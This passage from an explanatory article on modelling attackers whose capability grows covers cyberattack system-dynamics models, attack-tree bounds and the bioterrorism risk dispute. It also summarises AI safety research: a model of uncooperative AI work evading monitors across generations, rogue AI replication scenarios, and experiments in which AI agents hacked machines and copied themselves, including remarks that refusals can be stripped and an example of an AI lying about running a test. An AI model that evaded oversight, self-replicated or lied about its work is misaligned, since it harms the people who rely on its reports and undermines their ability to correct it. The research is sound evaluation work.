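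In Behara and colleagues' model, spending more on detection alone kept attacks high for longer, because detected attacks reveal weaknesses and known weaknesses make the company a more attractive target. This assumes that attackers learn about the weaknesses the company finds, which would often be false if the company kept them secret. Behara and colleagues called the model a proof of concept and had not yet calibrated it with real data.

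The stock in their reinforcing loop is how attractive the company is as a target. It affects whether attackers want to attack, but the attackers don't become more capable.

### A bank under denial-of-service attack

In *A financial evaluation of DDOS defences dynamics from an organisational perspective*, Zeijlemaker and Rouwette (2017) model attackers who learn. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many hijacked computers to overwhelm a website or network so that customers can't reach it. Zeijlemaker and Rouwette use the model to assess how long a bank's defences against these attacks will be worth their cost.

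The attackers can use a bandwidth attack, which sends more traffic than the network can carry and so mainly requires resources. Their other option is a targeted attack, which ties up one vulnerable part of the system, such as a database, and so needs less traffic but more skill and knowledge.

In the paper's *Appendices*, Zeijlemaker and Rouwette describe a stock of attack methods known to hackers, with two reinforcing loops. In one loop, hackers search for new methods when their attacks fail. In the other, existing methods become more common and easier to use. A failed attack can therefore leave the attackers more capable, which a kill chain would not show.

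The model contains many other loops. News of a successful attack spreads among hackers and attracts others, while arrests and the destruction of networks of hijacked computers reduce attacks for a time. These networks take an average of 17 months to recover. If the bank sees no attacks for three years, budget pressure leads it to weaken its defences. Strengthening them takes 4 to 26 months for redesign and another 9 to 14 for implementation.

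Zeijlemaker and Rouwette based the model on about 30 interviews and 36 months of data from the bank, then ran 5,000 simulations of a further 204 months. The financial value of the defences, roughly the damage they prevent minus the cost of the defences and of successful attacks, stayed fairly stable between months 60 and 120 and then fell sharply. One reason is that the bank shares some of its defences with other companies. As attacks grow, these are more often in use by the other companies, and the chance that the shared cloud defence has no capacity left rises from 5% to 25%. The bank needs more protection of its own, so its costs grow exponentially while the benefits grow only steadily.

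The researchers concluded that continually matching the attackers' strength might not be sustainable. More frequent upgrades made the financial value of the defences fall faster. Bringing more business onto one well-protected platform gave better results, but the simulation represented this option as faster growth in customers and funds, so the result may show only that defences are worth more when they protect a bigger bank.

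The attackers' growing knowledge contributed little to the decline. Targeted attacks are so rare in the model that fixing the relevant weaknesses faster improved the bank's protection but barely changed its finances. The simulated bank also keeps pace with the attackers' new methods from month 120.

The data aren't sufficient to test some of the most important loops. The bank suffered no successful attacks during the 36 months, so the data don't show what hackers do after a success. Zeijlemaker and Rouwette took the strength of the word-of-mouth effect from marketing research about customers. Their data on new attack methods ended in 2013, which left only one year to compare with the model.

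### AI systems that build AI systems

In 2026 the AI research group EleutherAI published a model of whether AI systems that help build their successors will remain under human oversight. The model tracks a population of AI work across generations of systems. It has no single attacker and no final step that completes an attack.

The model divides this work into two pools. Cooperative work supports human oversight and tends to produce future systems that do the same. Uncooperative work is work that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce future systems that also misbehave. The model classifies work by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

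Each pool reproduces itself. People and cooperative AI systems also produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers detect some of the misbehaviour and repair some of what they detect. But uncooperative AI systems develop ways to avoid detection, and new AI systems fail in new ways that existing monitors miss.

Leakage makes the uncooperative pool hard to eliminate. In the small model above, an attacker with 20% growth and 25% losses would gradually disappear. But if 5 new units leaked to the attacker every month, its resources would stay at 100, because the leak would exactly replace the net loss.

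### EleutherAI's equations

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour. One unit passes whenever total AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, however many months that takes. EleutherAI assumes that faster AI progress speeds up both pools equally, so it doesn't change the path they follow. In the table, a prime after a symbol, as in q_u′, means its rate of change per unit of this time.

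| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q_u′ = γ(F_u / F − q_u) | The uncooperative share of AI labour moves towards its share of new production |
| q_c = 1 − q_u | The rest of AI labour is cooperative |
| q_h′ = −q_h | Human labour stays constant, so it shrinks relative to AI labour |
| G = k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u | Uncooperative production before repair: leakage from AI, leakage from humans, and reproduction |
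| F_u = (1 − O_fix) G | Uncooperative production that escapes repair |
| F_c = (1 − k_cu) q_c + (1 − k_hu) q_h + (1 − δ) O_fix G | Cooperative production, including repaired work |
| F = F_c + F_u | Total production |
| b′ = F_m / F − ρb − b | Misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed |
| s′ = ρb − s | Misbehaviour that they have fixed |
| e′ = F_e / F − e | Accumulated ways of escaping detection |
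| F_m = c_m (q_c + q_h / a_H) | New monitoring by AI systems and humans |
| F_e = c_0 F + a_E c_m q_u | New evasion, both accidental and deliberate |
| O_fix = s / (b + s + e) | The fraction of misbehaviour that developers fix |
| O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e) | The fraction that they observe |

The results depend on the values of the constants. EleutherAI's central estimates are:

| Constant | Central value | Basis |
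|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI and from humans (k_cu, k_hu) | 0.062 | Calculated from current misbehaviour, assuming it is in balance |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work relative to cooperative work (k_uu) | 1 | Starting assumption |
| Rate of fixing known misbehaviour (ρ) | 1.27 | Anthropic's audits, where known misbehaviour halves about every four months |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring (a_E) | 2 | Judgement |
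| Advantage of AI over humans at monitoring (a_H) | 1 | Assumption |
| Share of intercepted work that is destroyed, not redirected (δ) | 0.7 | Rough judgement |
| Turnover of AI labour (γ) | 1.75 | Pace of major model releases |
| Monitoring and accidental evasion (c_m, c_0) | About 1 each | Set so that developers observe half of misbehaviour today and would continue to if most AI work stayed cooperative |

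At the start, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative and human labour counts for five times as much as AI labour. The 5% comes from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and the estimate that developers observe half of all misbehaviour.

With these values, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI chose, somewhat arbitrarily, as the line for high risk. It stops there because the uncooperative share of new work then equals the existing share. Once human labour is negligible, G is 0.062 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25, or about 0.30. Developers fix about 19% of this, down from 28% at the start, which leaves 0.24. Total production is 0.96, so a quarter of new work is uncooperative.

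The share crosses 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour. If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, that happens about 1.4 years after the two are equal.

### What would keep the share below 10%

EleutherAI changed one part of the model at a time to see what would keep the uncooperative share low:

| Change | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| Halve leakage from AI systems | Below 10% |
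| Uncooperative work reproduces less than 70% as well as cooperative work | Below 10% |
| Triple monitoring effort | Below 10% |
| Fix known misbehaviour six times as fast | Below 10%, but never much below 8% |
| Fix known misbehaviour more slowly than today | Rises towards complete takeover |
| Start with less uncooperative work | No change |

Faster repair has limited value because developers can't fix what they haven't observed. The starting share doesn't matter in the long run because the rates determine where growth and loss balance. For the same reason, the attacker in the small model levels off at 250 units from any starting amount.

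EleutherAI also varied seven of the quantities at random within ranges it considered plausible. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulations. If observed misbehaviour was no higher than today by the time AI labour equalled human labour, the chance of staying below 10% rose to 60%, and if it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. But every simulation that stayed below 10% had a counterpart that exceeded it with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so low observed misbehaviour could not establish that the situation was safe.

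### Weaknesses that EleutherAI acknowledges

The 25% figure lies outside the range where EleutherAI considers the model reliable. The equations describe a small uncooperative pool that mostly tries to avoid detection. A large pool might sabotage cooperative work or overwhelm the people trying to correct it, and developers might respond by moving money from AI development to safety. The central result is therefore safer to read as "above 10%" than as a prediction of 25%.

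The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating, although EleutherAI says that most of it isn't. For example, an AI system that lies about whether it ran a test doesn't usually cause its successors to lie. EleutherAI expects this to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%, which could reverse the main conclusion.

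Other simplifications might make the model too optimistic. The leakage and reproduction rates stay constant, although more capable AI systems might leak more or find better ways to influence their successors. When EleutherAI let these rates fluctuate, the proportion of simulations that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and type of fluctuation. The model also assumes that developers never "correct" cooperative work by mistake, so it can't properly measure the downsides of strict oversight.

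The model predicts that audits will find more misbehaviour in unchanged AI systems as monitoring improves. There is some evidence for this, since newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same old systems. This is only weak support for the rest of the model, because almost any theory in which tests get better would predict it.

### Rogue copies in AI 2027

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes similar feedback loops. People release copies of a capable AI system with starting money and instructions to earn more. As in METR's rogue replication model, the copies spend most of their income on running more copies. Governments shut down the most harmful ones, and cloud companies have to check their customers' identities. The population approaches a "saturation" point, where further growth becomes difficult.

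The scenario has about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. If that increase took five months, the population would be growing by 58% a month, net of losses. These dates already look too early, because in 2026 EleutherAI still described frontier models as unable to replicate on their own in the wild.

The total number of rogue AIs combines groups that grow and shrink at different rates. In November, 70% of them concentrate on earning money, which helps them make more copies. Only 3% have destructive goals, partly because governments target these first. A campaign that removed many harmless money-earners could sharply reduce the total without reducing the most dangerous group.

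The population's average skill also rises without any member learning. In early 2027, people steal and sell a stronger model, which soon replaces most of the existing rogue AIs. A count of copies would not show this change, but system dynamics can represent it with what Ford calls a co-flow, a second set of stocks and flows that tracks a property of the first, such as the average skill of the copies.

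### Thresholds and forecasts

In the small model, an attacker without outside help shrinks whenever losses exceed growth, whatever the two rates are. But predicting what a real attacker will do requires knowing both rates accurately. Suppose the best estimates are still 20% growth and 15% losses, but each could be wrong by three percentage points. After two years, the attacker could have anything from 79 to 1,224 units, and an analyst could not be sure whether the attacker was growing.

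Averages can also mislead when numbers are small. If each rogue copy makes another at an average rate of 20% a month and gets shut down at a rate of 15%, the population grows by 5% a month on average. But if these events happen independently and at random, a population that starts with one copy has a 75% chance of eventually dying out. Starting with ten copies reduces the chance to about 6%. A model that only tracks the average would show one copy growing smoothly to 1.05 and leave out the chance of extinction.

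Despite these problems, a model can help researchers decide what to measure. EleutherAI found that leakage and the reproduction of uncooperative work matter a great deal, while the starting share hardly matters in the long run. It recommends keeping old AI systems, along with the audits and working conditions of the time, so that researchers can retest them with better methods. If new audits eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in an old system, researchers can estimate how much there was and how much the original audit missed.

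## Whether a static tree can stand in for a dynamic model

An analyst can accept that attackers gain capability partway through an attack and still prefer an attack tree, which is easier to read and faster to calculate than a dynamic model. The tree could include the gains as extra branches, or the analyst could assume the attacker starts with every capability they might gain. If an attack takes an unexpected turn, the analyst could redraw the tree. A dynamic model also requires an estimate of how much attackers gain, and that estimate is usually a guess.

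### Writing gains into the tree

In the three-step example with rising skill, the attacker faces A with skill 1, B with skill 2 and C with skill 3. If the order of the steps is fixed, the analyst can work out these skill levels in advance and represent the attack in an ordinary tree with one AND node and three leaves, labelled "A with skill 1", "B with skill 2" and "C with skill 3". Multiplying the chances of success at the three leaves gives 6.7%, the same as the dynamic model.

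This takes more work if the attacker can choose the order. C now needs three leaves, because the attacker might reach it with skill 1, 2 or 3, and the tree needs a branch for each of the six possible orders. The number of orders grows very quickly:

| Steps | Possible orders | Possible sets of completed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 32 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | 1.05 million |

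The analyst can use the smaller numbers in the last column if the order of past successes doesn't matter, as in Alsuhibany's model of the spam filters. But a diagram with one node for each set of completed steps is a state-based model, even if the analyst calls it a tree.

Often only a few of the attacker's gains matter. One stolen password requires two versions of each later step it affects, with and without the password, which is manageable, but ten such gains could require 1,024 versions of a single step. Attack trees for real systems are already large without these extra versions. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019), a survey of mathematical methods for attack trees, calls building the trees by hand tedious and error-prone.

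A static tree can also understate an attacker's chance of success when a gain in capability is uncertain. Suppose, as in the section on kill chains, that B is optional and provides a tool that makes C easier. The tree has one branch for going straight from A to C, which works 2.4% of the time, and another for getting the tool first, which works 3.6% of the time. An OR node takes the larger value, so the tree gives 3.6%. But a sensible attacker would try B, then attempt C whether or not B worked, and succeed 5.3% of the time.

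To get that figure, the tree would need a leaf for failing at B. Static attack trees cannot include one because they are what Budde and Stoelinga call "coherent", meaning that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it unsuccessful. An attacker could not add failing at B to an attack in which B succeeded.

Loops are harder still, since an attack tree can't contain any. The analyst has to write out each repetition separately and choose where to stop, which can change the result. In the section on system dynamics, an attacker with 100 units of resources and net growth of 5% a month would have enough for a 200-unit step in the fifteenth month. A tree with 12 monthly repetitions would end at 180 units and show the step as impossible, while a tree with 15 would show it as possible.

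Software that searches for attacks often needs a similar limit. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) describes a tool that analysed a network of 17 machines in under 90 seconds, but only with the search limited to a depth of three. Another program took five seconds on a network of four machines, but at least two hours after researchers added one machine and a few more vulnerabilities.

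Even a large tree contains only the gains in attacker capability that someone thought of. Lippmann and Ingols criticise an analysis that concluded that removing a file-copying program from a web server would stop an attacker from bringing in tools for the next step. The attacker could have hidden the tools in ordinary web traffic or sent them along with the original break-in. Lippmann and Ingols suggest assuming instead that an attacker who controls a machine can download tools to it and launch further attacks from it. This takes less work than listing every method, and it doesn't depend on the list being complete.

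### Giving the attacker everything from the start

An upper-bound profile extends this assumption to the whole attack. In the three-step example, the attacker's skill is never above 3 at the start of a step. (Completing C would raise it to 4, but by then the attack is over.) The analyst can therefore use an ordinary tree with skill 3 throughout:

| Step | Starting profile (skill 1) | Rising skill | Upper-bound profile (skill 3) |
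|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| B | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| C | 4.7% | 27% | 27% |
| All three | 0.64% | 6.7% | 17% |

The two static results lie on either side of the dynamic one. This always happens if extra capability never makes a step harder and the attacker never loses anything they have. To see why, let s be the attacker's capability at the start, u the upper bound, and cᵢ the capability on reaching step i. Let pᵢ(c) be the chance that an attacker with capability c succeeds at that step. Since s ≤ cᵢ ≤ u, it follows that

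pᵢ(s) ≤ pᵢ(cᵢ) ≤ pᵢ(u)

The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each step. None of these is negative, so multiplying them keeps the order:

p₁(s) × … × pₙ(s) ≤ p₁(c₁) × … × pₙ(cₙ) ≤ p₁(u) × … × pₙ(u)

The result still holds if the size of a gain is uncertain, because the improving attacker's chance of success at each step is then an average of chances that all lie between those of an attacker who never improves and one with the upper-bound profile. It also holds if the attacker can choose between routes. An attacker with the upper-bound profile could copy the improving attacker's choices and would succeed at least as often at every step. The improving attacker could likewise copy the one who never improves.

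The static tree and the dynamic model must allow the same number of tries for the comparison to be fair. An attacker who gets five tries at C, and gains half a point of skill from each failure, succeeds 54% of the time. An attacker who starts at the maximum skill of 3 would succeed 79% of the time with five tries, but only 27% with one. An analyst who assumed maximum skill but forgot the retries would therefore get 27%, half the correct figure.

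If the profile is separate from the tree, as Pieters and colleagues recommend, the analyst can calculate both bounds by running the same tree twice. The results may be enough to make a decision. A company that would act only if an attack had at least a 20% chance of success would not need to act, because the upper bound is 17%. If its threshold were 0.1%, the lower bound would be high enough to justify acting. If its threshold were 5%, which lies between the bounds, it would need to know more about how the attacker improves.

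The gap between the bounds widens quickly as attacks get longer. Suppose an attack has six steps, with difficulties from 1 to 6, and each success still adds one point of skill. The improving attacker succeeds 1.6% of the time. The starting profile gives a success rate of about 1 in 11 million, and the upper-bound profile gives 30%.

An analyst can tighten the upper bound on skill by setting it separately for each step, at the highest skill the attacker could have on reaching that step. If the three steps have a fixed order, the bounds are 1, 2 and 3, which give the exact answer of 6.7%. If the attacker can choose the order, any step might come last, so all three need a bound of 3.

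### Finding everything within reach

To set an upper bound, the analyst has to know what the attacker could gain. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik published a method for working this out in 2002, which describes each attack step by what it requires and what it provides. A computer lists everything the attacker has at the start, finds every step whose requirements are on the list, and adds what those steps provide. It repeats this until there is nothing new to add.

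The burglar from the section on state-based models needs a drill, the alarm code and access to the house to get into the locked study. This time the burglar starts with only a crowbar, and the drill is in the garage, which can be entered only from inside the house.

| Round | Steps that have become possible | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Crowbar |
| 1 | Force the kitchen window | Access to the house |
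| 2 | Search the drawers; search the garage | Alarm code; drill |
| 3 | Drill through the study door | Access to the study |
| 4 | None | |

An analyst who looked only at the starting profile would have noticed that the burglar had no drill and called the study safe.

The procedure finds every item the attacker can get through the listed steps. The first step in any possible sequence requires only items the attacker had at the start. Those are already on the list, so the computer includes the step and adds the items it provides. Each later step requires only items the attacker had at the start or got from earlier steps, so the computer includes that step and adds its items too.

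The procedure is also fast, because every round except the last adds at least one gain. With 40 possible gains, it takes at most 41 rounds, whereas a full state-based model could have about a trillion states. Lippmann and Ingols considered the procedure the best research algorithm available in 2005, but it was practical only for networks of up to a few hundred machines, and they wanted to analyse networks of 10,000 or more.

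This speed depends on never removing anything from the list. The procedure therefore assumes that attacks are "monotonic", meaning that no step takes away something another step requires. This excludes, for instance, an attack that crashes a service the attacker would need later. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that methods based on this assumption cannot represent real-world situations. That is a good reason not to use the procedure to describe how an attack would unfold, but a weaker objection to using it for an upper bound, because ignoring losses can only make the list longer.

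The procedure treats the connections between machines as fixed, which is a more serious problem for an upper bound. Lippmann and Ingols point out that it therefore can't model an attacker who takes over a firewall and changes its rules. New rules could open routes to other machines, so the list would be too short. An analyst could correct this by adding the new routes to what an attacker gains from controlling the firewall.

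The list also contains no quantities. It can show that the attacker could get a password or reach a machine, but not how skilled they could become or how much money they could make.

### When attackers lose things or alert the defenders

Attackers use up some of their resources. A burglar with $500 might be able to bribe the babysitter for the alarm code or hire a van, but not both. An upper-bound profile that includes both is still an upper bound, but it exceeds what any burglar with $500 could do.

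Spending can also make the starting profile overstate the attacker's resources. If the burglar spends the $500 on the first step, they have nothing left for the second, but a tree that checks each step against the starting profile still counts the $500 as available. Lenin and colleagues' tool avoids this error by checking the total cost against the budget.

Defenders may react too. Suppose completing A sets off an alarm, and the defenders make B and C two points harder. The attacker still gains a point of skill from each success, but the chances at the three steps are 50%, 12% and 4.7%, so the whole attack succeeds only 0.28% of the time. That is less than half the 0.64% calculated from the starting profile, so 0.64% would no longer be a lower bound.

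If defenders can end the attack, the risk of detection also limits how much an attacker can collect. An attacker who takes ten optional steps, each with a 10% chance of detection, completes them all undetected only 35% of the time. The reachability procedure does not account for this risk.

None of this makes the upper bound too low, but it could be too low if extra capability sometimes hurts the attacker. For example, 4,000 hijacked computers might attract police attention when 400 would not. An analyst who assumed 4,000 from the start and modeled this effect could then underestimate an attacker who used only 400.

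### Redrawing the tree as things change

*Attack-tree series*, by Gadyatskaya and Mauw, proposes using a sequence of trees, one for each point in time. To make the trees comparable, the method gives them all the same goal, and a node that appears in several trees keeps its parent and its type (AND or OR). An analyst can still add branches or divide a leaf into smaller steps. Colours show which values have changed most since the previous tree.

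Gadyatskaya and Mauw tried this on fraud at cash machines, using annual industry data from 2010 to 2015. The tree had 20 nodes, but they had data for only five. In the tree for 2013, "transaction reversal" is red because its risk had risen sharply, although it accounted for just 9% of the total. Card skimming accounted for 82% but is white because its risk had barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst might prefer colours that reflect a node's share of the total.

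Attack trees redrawn each year can show that one type of fraud is becoming more common. Using them to follow an attack under way is much harder, because the defender has to notice what the attacker has gained, correct the tree and respond before the next step. A burglar may need only a few minutes to get from the kitchen to the study, and some gains, such as greater skill, are hard to see.

Even a tree that someone could redraw instantly would assume that the attacker stops improving at that moment. In the three-step example, the estimated chance of completing the remaining steps would be:

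| When the analyst redraws the tree | Redrawn tree | Rising-skill model |
|---|---|---|
| Before A | 0.64% | 6.7% |
| After A | 6.0% | 13% |
| After B | 27% | 27% |

The redrawn tree gives the right answer only when one step remains. It could still help someone responding to the attack, but someone deciding beforehand whether to connect a machine to the internet can use only the first row.

The trees in a series can represent stages of an attack instead of years. An analyst could give the attacker more skill in each successive tree, and the series would meet Gadyatskaya and Mauw's definition. But the definition doesn't include a rule for how success at A changes the next tree. The analyst would have to supply that rule, which is what makes a model dynamic.

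Attack graphs are better suited to following a live attack, because they show in advance what each step makes possible. Lippmann and Ingols describe systems that match security alerts to the steps in a graph. If the alerts arrive in the same order as the steps on a particular path, the attacker is probably following that path, and the defender can see what might come next. At the time of their review, researchers had tried this only on small, known scenarios.

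### Unknown numbers

Perhaps the best practical argument for a static tree is that a dynamic model needs information nobody has. An analyst can look up whether a machine has a known flaw, but not how much an intruder learns by exploiting it. Even simple gains take time to describe. One researcher whom Lippmann and Ingols cite needed between ten minutes and two hours to work out what exploiting a single vulnerability requires and what the intruder gains from it.

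Detail can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised a 2006 US government assessment for using unnecessarily complicated models that were far more detailed than the data could support.

But a fixed profile also relies on an assumed number, a gain of zero from each success, and usually nobody has measured that either. Zero is simple, and an analyst can't quietly adjust it to get a preferred answer. It may also be about right when the steps have little in common, but it is a poor guess when they are similar, as with the strict and simple spam filters.

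A static tree still requires other estimates. Gadyatskaya and Mauw had data for only a quarter of the nodes in their cash machine tree, and they weren't trying to model any gains. Using an upper-bound profile still requires estimating how much skill the attacker can gain. In the three-step example, the maximum skill is 3 only because each success adds one point. If each success added two, the maximum would be 5 and the upper bound would be 68%, not 17%.

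Some gains need no new numbers. The reachability procedure asks only whether a step provides something, so ignorance about rates of learning is no excuse for leaving out a stolen password. When a number is necessary, the analyst can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision:

| Chance of success that would change the decision | Skill gained per success needed to reach it |
|---|---|
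| 1% | 0.17 points |
| 5% | 0.85 points |
| 20% | 1.7 points |

The spam filter experiment suggested gains of 0.1 to 1 point, all of which would leave the chance of success below 20%. With a threshold of 1%, most gains in that range would lead to a different decision from the one a static tree supports.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

The 2006 bioterrorism assessment led to a dispute over whether analysts should assign fixed probabilities to the actions of people who adapt. The assessment used event trees, which engineers use to study accidents. An event tree starts from an initial event and branches into what might happen next, with a probability on each branch.

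The National Research Council found mathematical and statistical mistakes in the assessment and questioned how it modelled terrorists. Its committee argued that because terrorists adapt, assigning probabilities to their attacks or relying on tools such as event trees is problematic. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) responded to a draft with a technical review.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or an earthquake, depends on what the person estimating it knows. They recommended multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences to get a first indication of risk.

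Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. If experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely, a terrorist who sees it might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The third attack would then be the most likely, so publishing the ranking would have made it wrong.

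Keeping the assessment secret wouldn't solve the problem, because terrorists can also do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000.

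An attacker who knows only these probabilities will choose B, so the defender should protect against B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. With Brown and Cox's numbers, the expected deaths are:

| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
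| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(The last column assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.) A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can investigate should probably choose light protection against both plans, since its worst result is much better than the worst result of either alternative. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust choice over relying on a single estimated probability. The same approach would work if the attacker's gain in skill were unknown. The defender could compare defences across the whole plausible range of gains.

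Brown and Cox also claim that the risk in their example is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans. An attack does become less likely, because the attacker gives up if neither plan would work. But the table shows that the best available defence leaves 144,000 expected deaths when the attacker can investigate both plans, compared with 60,000 when the attacker can't investigate either.

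In *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016) take a position between the two sides. They treat the defender's actions as choices and the attacker's actions as probabilities that depend on those choices. The modelled attacker can therefore respond to the defences but need not always make the best decision.

The dispute is mainly about what attackers choose to do, and an attacker can adapt without growing stronger. In Brown and Cox's example, nothing the attacker does makes either plan easier. Investigating B raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60% to 72% only because it shows the attacker when to switch to A. An ordinary attack tree would give 60%, because an OR node takes the probability of its better branch. The analyst could get 72% from the same tree by calculating the chance that at least one plan would work (1 −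 0.4 × 0.7).

An attacker can also grow stronger without adapting. In the three-step example, the attacker follows the same plan whether or not their skill rises, so better predictions of their choices would make no difference. An event tree could represent the rise in skill with probabilities fixed in advance, giving step C a 27% chance of success after two earlier successes, 12% after one and 4.7% after none. The analyst would only have to recognise that the chance at C depends on what happened at A and B.

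## What tests of AI agents show about gains partway

A test could settle whether an AI agent's chance of succeeding at step C depends on what happened at steps A and B. But evaluators usually either score an agent on separate steps, each from a fresh start, or run a whole attack and count how often the agent finishes. Neither result shows how much one step helps with the next.

### What can change in an AI attacker

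An AI model's trained weights, and the skill stored in them, usually stay the same during an attack. But an agent can still strengthen its position by keeping notes, writing tools, collecting passwords and taking over machines, and it can use extra computing power to work for longer or run more copies. Its notes count as knowledge rather than skill, even if they describe a method that works, because another agent could read and follow them.

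Skill itself changes if the attacker retrains the model or replaces it with a better one. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an attacker could improve an agent with no outside help and the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip. The agent's performance on hacking puzzles from a high school competition rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level. Of the five kinds of improvement tested, which included more attempts and better instructions, only training the model on its own successful solutions changes its weights.

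Wei and colleagues distinguish computing power that an attacker spends during an attack from computing power spent beforehand on improving the agent. A static attack tree can represent improvement beforehand because it only changes the attacker's starting profile. An agent that captured a server with two H100s would, after four hours, have as much computing power as was spent on improvement beforehand. It could use this to retrain partway through the attack, which a threat model that holds the attacker's skill fixed would miss.

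### Replication tasks tested separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do the tasks needed to spread copies of themselves, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

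The best models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

These scores measure separate steps. An agent that fails to buy computing power can still score well on installing itself, because the testers provide a machine for that task. Nor can an agent spend money it earns in one task on the next. Completing a pathway requires success at every step, so the 60% is not the chance of completing one.

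### Breaking in and making a copy

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent on one machine to break into a second machine, copy a model and the software it needs onto that machine, and start the model. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests.

| Agent's model | Model it copied | Attempts, without refusals | Success rate |
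|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0% |
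| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 33% |

The rates exclude attempts in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so it succeeded in only 7% of all attempts. The rate that excludes refusals is probably more relevant to a criminal using the model, because people can remove refusals from a model whose weights are public.

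Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the second machine in every attempt they didn't refuse, but rarely got a working copy running. On a test of the break-in alone, they would have scored as high as Opus 4.6, which produced a working copy five times as often as Opus 4.5.

### Using each new machine to attack the next

Air and colleagues then had the copies attack further machines. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19% of the time against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The researchers started each later stage from a saved copy of a machine an agent had already captured and set up. If the rates were independent, an unbroken chain of three would succeed about once in 900 tries.

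The agents took full control more often at the later stages (94% and 96%) than at the first (64%), but they failed more often at copying the model. Because the targets at each stage had a different weakness, the falling rates don't show that the agents became less capable, and the higher break-in rates don't show that they had learned anything.

Qwen3.6-27B also completed an unbroken chain, spreading from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It had no human help after the one starting instruction. One completed chain shows that this is possible but not how often it would work.

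Each captured machine became the base for the next attack, but it may not have been necessary. The target machines in the four-country chain had public internet addresses, so the first agent could presumably have attacked all three itself. The attacker clearly gained a place to run another copy of the agent. To find out whether the captured machine also made the next break-in easier, the researchers would have had to attack the same target with and without it.

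An attacker using a commercial model could gain control of a second machine by spreading, but with a much weaker agent on it. Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Against the first target, Opus succeeded 81% of the time and Qwen 19%.

Air and colleagues name several barriers to this happening outside a laboratory:

- Their targets each had one simple weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally have.
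- The agents knew which machine to attack. In reality they would have to find one, and the researchers consider this probably the main bottleneck.
- The new machine needs powerful graphics chips and, for the largest Qwen model, about 119 gigabytes of storage. Few servers on the public internet have suitable chips.
- A leading commercial model acting on its own would first have to obtain its own weights, and might need much more hardware to run them.

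Some of these barriers would matter less to an attacker that had already made many copies of itself. For example, a hundred copies could search for vulnerable servers faster than one. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers supplied every target.

### Longer attacks and larger budgets

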